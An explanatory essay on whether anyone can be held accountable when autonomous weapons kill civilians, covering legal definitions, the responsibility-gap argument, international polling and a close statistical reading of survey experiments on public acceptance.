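# Accountability for unlawful civilian deaths and public acceptance of autonomous weapons

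## What does it mean to answer for a killing by an autonomous weapon?

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human input. Diplomats have discussed such weapons at the United Nations since 2013. One of the main objections to them is that if the machine kills the wrong people, nobody could justly answer for the deaths. Defenders often reply that officers in the chain of command will answer for them. Researchers have tested whether that assurance makes the public more willing to accept the weapons, and philosophers and lawyers have argued over whether anyone could fulfill it. Both debates depend heavily on the word "responsible", which has several meanings.

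### The weapon and its near relatives

An autonomous weapon itself selects a target and applies force to it. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025), by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of war, describes how this happens. After a person activates the weapon, its sensors measure such things as heat, shape, speed or radio signals. The weapon strikes when the readings match a stored "target profile", such as the radar signature of a type of military vehicle. The person who activated it therefore cannot determine in advance who or what it will hit, or exactly when or where (ICRC, 2026). Such a weapon does not need artificial intelligence, and the ICRC counts landmines as unsophisticated autonomous weapons.

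The usual modern example is the Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition (a small unmanned aircraft that circles over an area until it finds a target to crash into). The Harpy looks for enemy radars. Its manufacturer, Israel Aerospace Industries, calls it "fully autonomous" in a sales brochure, *HARPY Anti-Radiation Loitering Munition* (2025), and says on its product page that crews can launch it without knowing beforehand where the target is. According to *Algorithmic Aversion* (Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka, 2023), the people who launched it can no longer override it once it has found a matching target. The paper's experiment on 999 Americans is the main evidence on whether promises of accountability make people more willing to accept such weapons.

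A remote-controlled drone differs from an autonomous weapon only in that a human pilot decides what to hit, though the drone may navigate and land by itself. Software that only recommends targets also falls outside the ICRC's definition, since a person still has to act on the recommendation. In practice, the difference between such software and an autonomous weapon can be small. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, point out that someone whose whole job is to press a button when a light comes on is part of the process but doesn't control it.

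Governments now more or less share a description of autonomous weapons. On 4 September 2026, a UN expert group agreed by consensus to describe them as combinations of components "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" with deadly effect without a human operator stepping in. In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), the international lawyer Aurel Sari doubts that this settles much. In a modern network, one sensor may spot the target, a program elsewhere may confirm it, and a third device may fire. This combination changes with the circumstances. If the parts of the weapon can change from one attack to the next, the people involved can change too.

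The ICRC reports that armed forces currently use autonomous weapons mostly against objects such as incoming missiles, radars and warships, rather than people. They generally use them where there are no civilians, and a human supervisor can nearly always intervene. The Harpy, as described above, is an exception to the last point. The ICRC also reports that militaries are broadening the range of targets and situations for which they use these weapons.

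### One strike and the people behind it

In a hypothetical case, an international force is fighting insurgents. According to intelligence, there is a training camp at the edge of a village. The commander sends an autonomous drone, and its missile kills nine villagers. Rosendorf and colleagues gave their respondents a similar story, up to the point where the commander chooses the drone.

The political leader at the top of the chain of command, who has probably never heard of the village, decided to join the war and approved the limits on how the force may fight, including whether it may use autonomous weapons. The commander chose this camp, this weapon and this hour. The operator entered the search area and the target profile, launched the drone and, if its design allows, could have called it off. The developer and the procurement office are outside the chain of command. Years earlier, the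 developer set how close a match the sensors need before the weapon fires, and therefore how often it will mistake a man carrying a shovel for one carrying a rifle. The procurement office wrote the requirements, judged the test results and bought the system.

None of these people picked out the nine villagers. With a remote-controlled drone, someone would have picked them out on a screen, perhaps wrongly. The ICRC nonetheless rejects the idea that the machine makes a "decision". It holds that a human always decides to launch the weapon and carry out the attack, and that the humans who plan, decide on or execute an attack remain accountable for judging whether it is lawful. Much of the disagreement is about whether a decision to launch is enough of a decision about those nine people.

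### Senses of "responsible"

When the families ask who is responsible, they could get several true answers. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a philosophy chapter from Cambridge University Press, distinguishes three senses of the word. Causal responsibility means having played a part in the events that led to the result, so everyone in the chain has it, and so does the drone. Moral responsibility means being a fitting target of blame or praise. In the chapter's example, a laboratory scientist drops a tube of poison and kills her colleagues. She is to blame if she dropped it on purpose, but not if she stumbled because a fly got in her eye, although she caused the deaths either way. Role responsibility consists of the duties that come with a post. The commander already had a duty to check who was in the village before anything went wrong, and if he neglected it, he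 becomes a candidate for blame.

Criminal liability is narrower: it means that a court may convict and punish. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven note that criminal law usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity, while some civil liability, the kind that ends in damages, requires only a fairly simple causal control over events. In principle a manufacturer could owe the families money when no court could convict its engineers. The two philosophers also warn that a strong political will to hold someone responsible does not supply the missing conditions. Prosecuting a person who lacked the relevant control may be unfair, and the charge may not hold up in court. (Command responsibility, the rule that makes a superior criminally liable for failing to prevent or punish crimes by subordinates, has conditions of its own.)

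Under the law of state responsibility, the country that sent the drone owes reparation if its forces broke international law. It can owe reparation even if no individual is guilty of a crime.

Accountability, finally, means having to explain one's conduct to others and face consequences for it. It can take the form of a criminal trial, an inquiry, a reprimand or the loss of a command. People who are held accountable are not always morally responsible, so a promise that officers "will be held accountable" leaves open whether they will deserve it. An army can dismiss a blameless officer to calm an angry public, or let a culpable one retire on a full pension.

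### Four kinds of civilian death

The law treats the same nine deaths very differently depending on what the commander was thinking. Because a machine can be neither malicious nor careless, the discussion below sorts the deaths by what the people behind the weapon knew and intended.

Suppose first that the commander knew there was no camp and sent the drone to punish the village for feeding insurgents. He then deliberately killed civilians, which is a war crime. The weapon's autonomy makes no difference, because he used it as he might have used a rifle.

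Suppose instead that he had read a warning that farm workers gather at the site, knew that the drone often confuses tools with weapons, and launched anyway without checking. He was reckless, because he saw a serious risk and took it without justification. The killings are normally unlawful, since attackers must do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. The law is less settled on whether they are also criminal. Some international judges have held that recklessness is enough for the war crime of attacking civilians, but the Rome Statute, the founding treaty of the International Criminal Court, generally requires intent and knowledge. A national court might convict him of a lesser crime such as manslaughter.

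In the third version, the commander did his checks, the intelligence looked sound, and the drone had performed well in tests, but the weapon still misidentified villagers as insurgents. This is an honest mistake. If the commander's belief was reasonable given what he could have known, the deaths are normally not a crime and, on the usual view, not a breach of the law of war either. Carelessness falls between this case and the previous one. It can breach the duty to take precautions without making anyone a war criminal.

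In the last version, the camp is real, and the commander expects the blast to kill a family living next to it. He strikes because he judges the camp important enough. Under the law of war, the family's deaths are lawful if he takes feasible precautions and the civilian harm he expects is not excessive in relation to the military advantage. If the expected harm is excessive, the attack is unlawful, and it is a war crime if the excess is clear and he knows it.

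So a promise to punish unlawful killings covers the first two versions and normally leaves out the other two. In their experiment, Rosendorf and colleagues told one group of respondents that officers were responsible for minimising the risks and would be held accountable if the strike led to "the unlawful killing of civilians". But the danger in the story was that the drone might wrongly identify civilians as targets, and many such errors would be honest mistakes. A careful respondent could believe the accountability statement entirely and still expect nobody to answer for the nine villagers, though it is unclear how many people read it that closely.

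### The responsibility gap

The argument that nobody could answer for such deaths is called the responsibility gap. It concerns cases in which an autonomous weapon wrongfully kills people whom no human chose as targets, in a way that no human could control or foresee. The argument is that blaming any human would be unfair and blaming the machine would make no sense, because a machine cannot deserve punishment, so no one can justly be held responsible.

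The philosopher Robert Sparrow (2007) gives the best-known illustration in *Killer Robots*. An aircraft directed by a sophisticated artificial intelligence bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly shown that they want to surrender. Sparrow stipulates that there was no targeting error or confusion in the orders, and that the machine knew the full situation and acted for reasons. It may have calculated that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden, wanted to frighten the soldiers looking on, or sought revenge for the destruction of other robots. A human pilot who did this would immediately be charged with a war crime. Sparrow asks whether to try the robot, its programmers, the officer who ordered its use, or no one, and finds none of these options satisfactory. Because he also holds that a just war requires someone who can be held responsible for the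 deaths in it, he concludes that using such weapons would be unethical.

Sparrow allows that accidents happen in any war and that sometimes no one is justly to blame for them. He objects to a weapon for which this would be the typical outcome. He also has a much more capable machine in mind than the Harpy. He thinks weapons that are autonomous only in the "fire and forget" sense raise no ethical questions beyond those of other long-range weapons. The surveys and the ICRC use "autonomous" far more broadly, so a person can accept Sparrow's argument and still think that many of the weapons now called autonomous leave no gap in responsibility.

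A gap also differs from what philosophers call the problem of many hands. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* illustrates that problem with the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987, killing nearly 200 people. A crew member had gone to sleep and left the doors open, somebody else had failed to check them, and the designers had also made mistakes. Many people were to blame, and it was hard to work out who was to blame for what. An investigation can help with that, but it would not help in the case of the surrendering soldiers if Sparrow is right that nobody is to blame for killing them.

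### How to read a survey experiment

An ordinary opinion poll, which asks everyone the same question, can show how many people oppose autonomous weapons but is a poor guide to what would change their minds. In a survey experiment, researchers write several versions of a text and randomly assign each respondent one to read. The groups are then alike on average in age, politics and everything else, so a difference in their answers must come from the text or from chance. To assess whether chance explains the difference, researchers calculate how often one at least that large would occur if the text had no effect. If the figure is below 5%, they conventionally call the difference statistically significant. Rosendorf and colleagues divided their respondents among five versions of the village story. The control group read the story without added information. Everyone then chose between the remote-controlled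 and the autonomous drone.

Results of this kind are often reported as odds ratios. In the control group, 7% chose the autonomous drone, so the odds were 7 to 93, or about 0.075. An odds ratio of 1 means no difference between two groups, and a ratio of 2 means the odds double. Here, doubling would raise the odds to about 0.15, or roughly 13% of people. If 50% of the control group had chosen the drone, the same ratio of 2 would have meant a rise to 67%. An odds ratio therefore gives little indication of how many people changed their minds unless the starting percentage is also reported.

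It is easy to read too much into a null result, which is a failure to find a statistically significant difference. Suppose 200 people read each of two versions, and 15% of one group and 18% of the other choose the autonomous drone. With groups of that size, the three-point gap could easily be due to chance. But the same data are compatible with a true effect anywhere from a fall of about four points to a rise of about ten, and a ten-point rise would matter to any defence ministry. Rosendorf and colleagues had a null result on accountability, and they do not treat it as evidence that responsibility did not matter to their respondents at all.

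## Do people oppose autonomous weapons because nobody would answer for them?

In polls across dozens of countries, opponents of autonomous weapons usually outnumber supporters. When the market research company Ipsos gave opponents a list of possible concerns, about half selected the concern that the weapons would be "unaccountable". Campaigners for a ban cite both findings. The polls are strong evidence that many people oppose the weapons, but much weaker evidence of how much accountability explains that opposition.

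### How many people are opposed

The newest figures are mostly American. On 25 February 2026, the polling firm Morning Consult surveyed 1,976 adults for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington. The Pentagon was then in a public dispute with the AI company Anthropic over limits on military use of its technology. According to ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026), 79% wanted a human to make the final decision before any use of lethal force. While 21% wanted the United States to develop and deploy AI-controlled weapons, 49% wanted it to research them without deploying them, and 13% opposed the research too.

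A month later, Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a telephone survey of 1,397 adults, found that 51% opposed the military's use of AI to select targets and 36% supported it. That question also covers software that only recommends targets to a person, so some of the 51% may have been objecting to such software rather than to autonomous weapons. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, or ARI (2026), found that 66% wanted the military to have safeguards against fully autonomous weapons with no human oversight. But its question also mentioned domestic mass surveillance, and respondents who cared only about surveillance would have said yes too.

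Americans were more evenly split in a 2025 Gallup survey. Vigers and Lall report in *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts* that 48% opposed the US developing autonomous weapons and 39% supported it. When Gallup asked respondents to suppose that other countries developed the weapons first, support rose to 53% and opposition fell to 32%.

Outside the United States, most of the evidence comes from Ipsos, which has polled on the subject since 2017. Ipsos told respondents that the weapons would select and attack targets "without human intervention", unlike present-day drones, and asked how they felt about their use in war. In 2017, 56% were opposed. Ipsos' *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries* (2019) reported 61% opposition in late 2018. Ipsos' *Global Survey Highlights Continued Opposition to Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2021) again reported 61% opposition, with 21%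 in support, among 20,505 adults in 28 countries. Supporters outnumbered opponents only in India. However, Ipsos polls online, and its respondents in India and nine other countries are more urban, better educated or richer than the general population there. In autumn 2024, Ipsos polled 20,025 adults in 27 countries for Lex International, but its announcement, *New 27-country poll explores opinions for development, use of autonomous weapons systems* (2024), gives no results. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports a separate survey of nine countries in January 2026, which found that fully autonomous lethal force was the least popular of six military uses of AI in every country.

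The oldest of these polls, also American, dates from 2013, when the political scientist Charli Carpenter surveyed 1,000 people through YouGov. Her openDemocracy article *How scared are people of “killer robots” and why does it matter?* reports that 55% were opposed, nearly 40% of the sample strongly so, and 26% were in favour. In 2018 Ipsos found 52% of Americans opposed and 24% in favour. So opposition in the United States has stayed at about half for over a decade, while support may have grown from a quarter to more than a third. The questions differ too much to be sure of that growth, and it does not fit the Morning Consult poll, in which 21% would deploy the weapons.

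The polls also differ on age. Across 28 countries, Ipsos found that opposition rose from 54% of people under 35 to 69% of those aged 50 to 74. Quinnipiac found the opposite pattern among Americans asked about AI target selection. The youngest adults opposed it by 69% to 24%, while those born before 1946 supported it by 47% to 32%. The American figures give reason to doubt that opposition will fade as a more technical generation grows up.

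### Public opinion and the "public conscience"

Polls about weapons matter more than most polls on defence because the law of war refers to public conscience. Delegates to the Hague peace conference of 1899 knew that their treaty was incomplete and did not want armies to treat whatever it left out as permitted. They therefore included the Martens clause, named after the Russian delegate Fyodor Martens. Under a modern version, in a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, "the principles of humanity and the dictates of the public conscience" still protect people in cases existing law does not cover.

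In *How to Engage the Public on the Ethics and Governance*, Millar and Moon argue that autonomous weapons are just the kind of case the Martens Clause is for. Governments speak of keeping "meaningful human control" over lethal force but struggle to define it. Millar and Moon say that because the clause appeals to the public conscience, the public should help decide how much control is enough, and that well-designed polls are one way to ask.

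Human Rights Watch had already invoked the clause in 2012, when it urged states to consider how many people found the idea of such weapons shocking. Carpenter points out that the group had only anecdotes at the time, and presents her survey as a better test. She also writes that international law requires American policymakers to take American public opinion into account, but this overstates the clause. It protects people in war, and its wording does not require a government to commission a poll or follow one.

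The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that Human Rights Watch co-founded, commissioned the later Ipsos polls. It has used polling to press diplomats. As a UN meeting opened in Geneva in November 2019, Human Rights Watch (2019) announced that almost three in four people in ten European countries wanted their governments to work for a treaty banning the weapons. The campaign sometimes describes the poll questions imprecisely. After the 2018 poll, Human Rights Watch reported that most people opposed the "development" of the weapons, although Ipsos had asked about their use in war. Many people distinguish between the two, and half of Morning Consult's respondents chose research without deployment.

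Lawyers disagree about whether any of this has legal force. Some read the clause as a reminder that customary law still binds states where no treaty applies, which would mean it cannot outlaw a weapon by itself. Another argument is that the public conscience may have no role here, because the clause applies to cases that existing law does not cover, and the rules on distinguishing civilians from fighters and on taking precautions already apply to every weapon. Others give the clause independent force, at least as a guide to interpreting unclear rules. Millar and Moon, who favour using it, acknowledge that legal scholars often disagree about how to interpret and apply it.

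Even a lawyer who takes the strong view may doubt that a poll measures conscience. Conscience should be fairly steady, but opposition in China rose by 24 percentage points between the Ipsos polls of January 2017 and December 2018. Question wording can also strongly influence answers. Millar and Moon imagine a poll asking whether the government should develop "phased cyclotrons" to guard against terrorism. Respondents could answer readily without knowing what a phased cyclotron is, because they have opinions about terrorism. Mentioning terrorists may also make people angry, and Millar and Moon cite experiments in which anger made people more punitive.

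Gallup found that support rises from 39% to 53% if other nations go first. This need not be more evidence of the same instability, because a person can think a weapon repugnant and still want her country to have it if its enemies do, as many people have thought about nuclear weapons. Polls like these do show that unease about autonomous weapons extends well beyond the campaign, which is useful to a diplomat who wants a treaty. But they fall well short of establishing what the public conscience dictates, especially as majorities differ from country to country.

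### What soldiers think

Some of Carpenter's respondents rejected the campaign for a ban because they thought only the military should make such decisions. But opposition to autonomous weapons was higher among serving personnel, veterans and military families than among the general public, and highest among troops on active duty. One active-duty respondent wrote that humans are "the moral check on military actions".

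This result is much weaker than it sounds. *Survey shows widespread public opposition to 'killer robots'* (2013), a release from Carpenter's university, gives a margin of error of 3.6% for the poll as a whole. Active-duty troops make up well under 1% of American adults, so a sample of 1,000 that mirrored the population would include only about half a dozen of them. The figure for veterans and families is based on more people, but still only a fraction of the sample.

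Verdiesen (2017), in *Agency perception and moral values related to Autonomous Weapons*, studied military opinion in an experiment on 239 soldiers and civilian staff of the Dutch Ministry of Defence. Each respondent read one of three stories. In the first, a person operated a drone remotely. In the second, an autonomous weapon did the same thing with the same outcome. The third also featured an autonomous weapon, but described it as able to plan and set its own goals.

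The staff had more trust and confidence in the human-operated drone and supported its actions more. They also thought it showed more respect for human dignity, even though the actions and outcome were identical. The autonomous weapons made them more anxious, but they judged the actions equally fair in all the stories. They attributed more agency to an autonomous weapon than to the human-operated drone, rating it higher on qualities such as thought, free will and setting goals, even when the story gave it no such abilities. Verdiesen had instead expected military people to regard it as one more tool.

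So the Dutch staff shared the general preference for a human operator, and their reasons seem to have included more than accuracy. But Verdiesen did not test a comparable group of ordinary civilians, so we can't tell from her experiment whether soldiers are more wary than the public. Also, 32 more people completed the neutral story about an autonomous weapon than the one about a human-operated drone. Verdiesen suggests that this may have been due to a software fault, or that some people may have expected a survey about autonomous weapons and left when they got an ordinary drone. The second explanation would make the groups less comparable.

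### Reasons on a list

The best-known evidence on accountability comes from a follow-up question that Ipsos put only to opponents. The 2018 wording was "which of the following concerns you?" The choices included the four concerns below as well as cost, "something else" and "I don't know", and respondents could tick more than one.

| Concern, as a percentage of opponents | 2018, all 26 countries | 2018, United States | 2020–21, all 28 countries |
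|---|---|---|---|
| They would cross a moral line because machines should not be allowed to kill | 66 | 70 | 66 |
| They would be unaccountable | 54 | 36 | 53 |
| They would be subject to technical failures | 45 | 19 | 42 |
| They would be illegal | 21 | 19 | 24 |

Human Rights Watch (2021) presented the latest of these figures as what concerned opponents "the most". But with the question as worded in 2018, respondents were not asked which concern was greatest. Someone who cared deeply about the moral line and slightly about accountability would have ticked both boxes, and each tick counted the same.

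The percentages also cover only people who opposed the weapons. In 2020–21, 61% of respondents were opposed and 53% of those ticked "unaccountable", which is about a third of all respondents. The equivalent figure for the United States in 2018 was about one in five, which is relevant to the experiments because most of their participants are American.

Ipsos also didn't ask supporters the question. A belief can only explain why some people oppose the weapons and others don't if it is more common among opponents. If half of the supporters also expected nobody to answer for the deaths, but accepted that in exchange for safer soldiers, the belief wouldn't explain which side people take. Across all 26 countries, the share of people who opposed the weapons is also almost unrelated to the share of those opponents who ticked "unaccountable", with a correlation of about −0.1. In Germany, 72% opposed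 the weapons and 35% of those opponents ticked it, compared with 41% and 77% in Israel. Translation may account for some of the scatter, since "unaccountable" has no exact equivalent in many languages.

The English word "unaccountable" is ambiguous too. "They'd be unaccountable" describes the weapons, but one respondent may mean that no officer would go to prison, another that a machine cannot be put on trial, and a third that nobody could stop it once it was loose. A promise to punish officers addresses only the first worry. But the list may also understate how much accountability matters. Someone who believes that machines should not be allowed to kill may believe it partly because a machine cannot answer for what it does, and may see no need to select accountability as well.

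### Reasons in people's own words

A list of reasons suggests objections that respondents may never have thought of. Ticking a box takes little effort, and people who already dislike the weapons have little reason to leave a plausible objection blank. In 2020–21 nearly a quarter of opponents ticked "illegal", although no treaty banned autonomous weapons as such. Some may have had a legal argument in mind, but most probably ticked it because it sounded right.

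Carpenter avoided the problem by asking people to explain their view in their own words. She then sorted the comments by theme, starting with those from about 500 respondents. The most common objection was that machines cannot match human judgement of a situation. Many people stressed accountability without prompting, and others mentioned human empathy or the chance of machine error. Quite a few called the idea terrifying or repulsive. Among supporters, the most common reason was protecting American troops. Carpenter warned that this preliminary sorting might change, but it shows that some people think of accountability before a pollster suggests it. Rosendorf and colleagues also collected unprompted reasons in their 2022 experiment.

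Carpenter tested whether "lethal robots" alarmed people more than "robotic weapons" and found almost no difference. But the political scientist Michael Horowitz has questioned how much people's answers mean when pollsters ask about the weapons "in a vacuum".

Even a reason that someone volunteers may not be what keeps her opposed. Suppose a woman thinks that machines should never kill people, and also that it would be outrageous if nobody went to prison for their mistakes. If a general convinces her that the responsible colonel will go to prison, she no longer has the second objection, but she is as opposed as before because of the first.

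The Ipsos figures give a rough idea of how many people are not in her position. Among American opponents in 2018, 70% ticked the moral objection, so at most 30% of opponents, or about 16% of all the Americans polled, can have ticked "unaccountable" without it. Everyone else either did not oppose the weapons or had a moral or other objection that a promise of accountability would leave untouched. The calculation takes the answers at face value, which is generous for the reasons above, and it does not allow for people who weigh their objections against the benefits and might change sides if one objection shrank.

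The reverse can also happen. A man who has never thought about accountability, and who fears only that the drone will hit the wrong people, might worry less on hearing that the commander's career depends on the outcome, because he may expect the commander to check the village more carefully before launching. The promise would have moved him even though he would never have ticked "unaccountable". Measuring how common either reaction is requires a survey experiment.

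## Does promising to hold officers accountable raise support?

In June 2022, Rosendorf and colleagues gave two groups of Americans the same story, but promised only one group that officers would be held accountable for unlawful killings. In that group, 16% preferred the autonomous drone to one with a human pilot, compared with 14% in the other. A gap that small could easily be due to chance. But the experiment had too few people to detect a moderate effect, and a second survey by the same team suggests that the promise didn't change what people believed about accountability.

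### Two drones and a village

The 999 respondents were adult US citizens who took the survey through Prolific, an online polling platform, between 7 and 9 June 2022. Quotas kept the numbers of Republicans, Democrats and Independents about equal. University degrees were more common in the sample (63%) than among Americans as a whole (48%).

The story had three parts. In the first, the respondents' country had joined a UN-mandated task force to end the jihadist group Boko Haram's insurgency in Nigeria. In the second, the task force had intelligence about a suspected training camp in a nearby village, and its commander was choosing which of two drones to send. The third described the drones. Either would keep the UN troops out of danger but might kill civilians wrongly identified as targets.

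The control group read nothing more, while the other four groups read a figure for each drone's risk of mistaking civilians for insurgents, supposedly taken from earlier operations. The risks were equal for two of these groups. The remote-controlled drone's risk was modestly higher for the third group and much higher for the fourth. Rosendorf and colleagues kept all the figures fairly low because respondents might have considered a high-risk strike indiscriminate whichever drone carried it out. They took some guidance from the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, whose data on American drone strikes suggest that about one in eight of the dead were civilians.

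One of the two equal-risk groups also read the accountability statement. According to the summary in *Algorithmic Aversion*, this group read that officers in the chain of command were responsible for keeping these risks low and would be held accountable if the strike killed civilians unlawfully. Because the two equal-risk groups differed only in this statement, comparing them isolates its effect. Comparing the group that read it with the control group would mix its effect with that of the risk figures.

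Respondents then said which drone the commander should use. They could answer "neither", but had to pick one anyway. The results therefore include people who would rather nobody bombed the village, and they measure a preference between two weapons rather than approval of either. This is one reason support looks so much lower here than in the polls. An American who wants the army to have autonomous weapons, as 39% did in the Gallup survey, may still want a pilot in charge of this strike.

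### Accuracy changed many more minds than the promise did

| What respondents read about the risk to civilians | Respondents | Chose the autonomous drone | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| No figures (control group) | 216 | 16 | 7% |
| Equal for both drones | 202 | 28 | 14% |
| Equal for both drones, plus the accountability statement | 189 | 31 | 16% |
| Modestly higher for the remote-controlled drone | 188 | 117 | 62% |
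| Much higher for the remote-controlled drone | 204 | 137 | 67% |

The counts of people who chose the autonomous drone are a reconstruction. *Algorithmic Aversion* gives the 7% and a series of odds ratios, and only one set of whole numbers fits them all. (Multiplying up from the rounded 7% gives 13% instead of 14% in the second row, which makes no difference to the argument.)

Support for the autonomous drone rose by far the most when it was the more accurate one. Compared with equal risk, a modest advantage multiplied the odds of choosing it by 10.24, an increase that chance would produce less than once in a thousand times. A much larger advantage added little, multiplying the odds by a further 1.241, and chance would produce a gap at least that big about 31% of the time (p = 0.308). People seem to have cared much more about which drone was safer for civilians than about how much safer it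 was.

The smaller rise from 7% to 14% is harder to interpret. The equal-risk text doubled the odds of choosing the autonomous drone (odds ratio 2.011, p = 0.034), although nothing in it favours that drone. Rosendorf and colleagues suggest that some people assume the autonomous drone is worse at distinguishing civilians from insurgents unless told otherwise. The result is no longer significant when they weight the sample to resemble the population or drop respondents who could not recall the risk figure.

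A separate survey gives their explanation better support. In it, 300 Americans read the control group's story and estimated the risks themselves. On average, they put the risk of misidentification at about 55% for the autonomous drone and 37% for the remote-controlled one. The odds that someone chose the autonomous drone were about 3.6% higher for each additional percentage point by which their estimates favoured it. But people who thought the risks were roughly equal still tended to prefer the remote-controlled drone.

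In the last two groups, 38% and 33% chose the remote-controlled drone even after reading that its pilot was the greater danger to civilians. Some may have disbelieved or skimmed the figures. The others must have had a reason other than accuracy, and concern about who would answer for the deaths is an obvious candidate. But neither group read the accountability statement. The researchers tested it only where the risks were equal, and there most people could still prefer the pilot out of a general distrust of the machine's aim.

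### How large an effect could the experiment have missed?

For the accountability statement, the odds ratio was 1.219 and the p-value 0.484, far from statistically significant. We can use these two numbers to calculate how large the true effect could still be, working with the logarithm of the odds ratio because the uncertainty is about the same in both directions on that scale. The natural logarithm of 1.219 is 0.198. A p-value of 0.484 means that this estimate is 0.70 standard errors from zero, so one standard error is 0.198 ÷ 0.70, or about 0.283. The 95% confidence interval, which is the range of true effects reasonably compatible with the data, extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, from −0.36 to 0.75. As odds ratios, that is roughly 0.7 to 2.1. The promise might have lowered support by about five percentage points or raised it by about ten.

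An experiment's power is its chance of detecting an effect of a given size if the effect is real. With 202 people in one group and 189 in the other, this experiment had the customary 80% power only if the promise raised support from 14% to about 25%. If the true rise was five points, the experiment had about a one in four chance of detecting it. Detecting a rise that small with 80% power would take about 850 people in each group, more than four times as many.

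A five-point rise would increase support for autonomous weapons by a third, but four in five people would still prefer the pilot. The experiment is therefore already bad news for an official who hopes to make these weapons popular by promising accountability. It is much less informative for a psychologist who wants to know whether people give accountability any weight at all.

A second, larger survey narrows the range somewhat. Rosendorf and colleagues randomly assigned another 1,037 Americans to read the control text, the equal-risk text or the equal-risk text with the promise, then asked them about the differences between the two drones. The promise again made no significant difference. If the three groups were about equal in size, each had some 345 people, and the margin of error on the gap would have been about five points instead of seven. The observed gap must then have been smaller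 than about five points, which makes a true rise of more than ten points very hard to believe. A rise of two or three points remains quite possible. By comparison, the modest accuracy advantage made a difference of 48 points.

### What people believed about accountability

In the second survey, 57% said that legal accountability for civilian deaths would be harder to establish with the autonomous drone, and 55% said the same of moral responsibility. Most respondents, then, more or less accepted the premise of the responsibility gap. This makes it unlikely that the promise failed because people already saw no difference between the drones. People who expect the army to punish someone whichever drone it uses, or to punish nobody whichever it uses, have no accountability objection to the autonomous one.

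Thinking that accountability would be harder with the autonomous drone didn't seem to affect whether people chose it. For each step on a five-point scale, the odds ratio was 0.991 for legal accountability (p = 0.919) and 0.979 for moral responsibility (p = 0.806). These estimates are far more precise than the one from the experiment. The same calculation as before gives an interval of about 0.83 to 1.18 for legal accountability. In a group where 14% choose the autonomous drone, moving two steps along the scale, from "no difference" to the strongest answer, would leave the share between about 10% and 18%.

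This is probably the best evidence in *Algorithmic Aversion* that accountability matters little to the choice, but it is only a correlation, because participants were randomly assigned to read the promise but not to hold particular beliefs. People who follow military affairs, for example, might be both more aware of the legal difficulties and more comfortable with new weapons. Their comfort would make them more likely to choose the autonomous drone and their legal worries would make them less likely to, so the two effects could cancel out in the figures. The finding held when the researchers accounted for other factors, which makes such an explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

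Only 8 of the 216 people in the control group mentioned responsibility when asked to explain their choice in their own words. Most of those who preferred the pilot wrote about mistakes, saying that a person could better tell civilians from "the bad guys" or that the technology wasn't good enough yet. Carpenter's respondents in 2013 raised accountability much more readily, but she asked why people supported or opposed autonomous weapons in general, which invites thoughts about law and politics. A respondent choosing a drone for one strike on one village is more likely to think about who will be hit.

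The count of eight may also be a little low, because people do not always use the words researchers look for. One respondent wrote that if a drone is killing people, "it needs to be done by human hands". Others wanted a person to make the final decision. Those comments could express a view about responsibility, a view about compassion, or a feeling the respondent has never analyzed. Still, even if the true number were three times as high, it would be about one respondent in nine.

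### Is it about dignity instead?

If neither accuracy nor accountability explains why a third of people stuck with the pilot, the moral objection may. Many philosophers and campaigners argue that a machine that kills people violates their dignity, however accurate it is, because it treats them as objects or data points. Among opponents in the Ipsos polls, the most common concern was that machines should not be allowed to kill.

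A month after the main experiment, Rosendorf and colleagues surveyed 836 of their respondents again. They asked how far people agreed that "even terrorists should be treated with dignity" and that "only humans should be allowed to kill other humans". They also described a government that was considering an autonomous machine for executing prisoners, and asked whether using the machine would be a more serious violation of the prisoners' dignity. They averaged each person's three answers to score their concern about dignity.

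People with higher scores were less likely to have chosen the autonomous drone. This association was statistically significant, but not when the researchers weighted the sample to match the population. In the two groups where the autonomous drone was more accurate, the score no longer significantly predicted people's choices. Rosendorf and colleagues infer that people set the objection aside when doing so would spare civilians.

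It is unclear whether the score measures dignity. Agreeing that only humans should kill humans is close to stating a preference for the pilot, so people who agree would probably choose the pilot anyway. The second survey asked about dignity more directly, and 71% saw no difference between the two drones, but 41% said that being killed by the computer program was less ethical. Nobody in the main experiment used the word "dignity" when explaining their choice, although some wrote that computers lack compassion or that a pilot could decide not to fire. Many people seem to think there is something wrong with a machine killing people, but they don't explain it the way philosophers do.

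In the second survey, respondents also compared the drones on eight points that might explain their choices: the risk of misidentification, the chance of completing the mission, cost, whether the drone would make leaders less restrained in using force, legal accountability, moral responsibility, ethics and dignity. Beliefs about misidentification, the mission and ethics predicted which drone people chose, but beliefs about the other five points, including legal accountability and moral responsibility, did not.

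I would be a mistake to lean on that comparison for a ranking, however.

The analysis of respondents' reasons rests on about 160 people from the control condition. If 7% of them chose the autonomous drone, as in the main experiment, only about a dozen people did, far too few to tell eight overlapping reasons apart. There is better evidence that accuracy matters. *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, by Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues, later found similar responses to information about risk in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China.

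### Did the promise change anyone's mind about accountability?

An experiment on a promise can only show whether accountability matters if the promise changes what people expect to happen. Political scientists call a question that tests this a manipulation check. Kane (2024), in *More than meets the ITT*, a guide to non-significant results in survey experiments, lists a failed manipulation among seven reasons why a study may find nothing even though the hypothesis is true. (ITT stands for "intention to treat", the difference between groups as the researchers assigned them.)

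The main experiment included a check on the risk figure but not on the promise. The second survey comes closer to checking the promise, because it asked both people who had read it and people who hadn't to compare the drones on accountability. Those who had read that officers would be held accountable were about as likely as the others to say that accountability was harder with the autonomous drone, and the groups' answers did not differ significantly.

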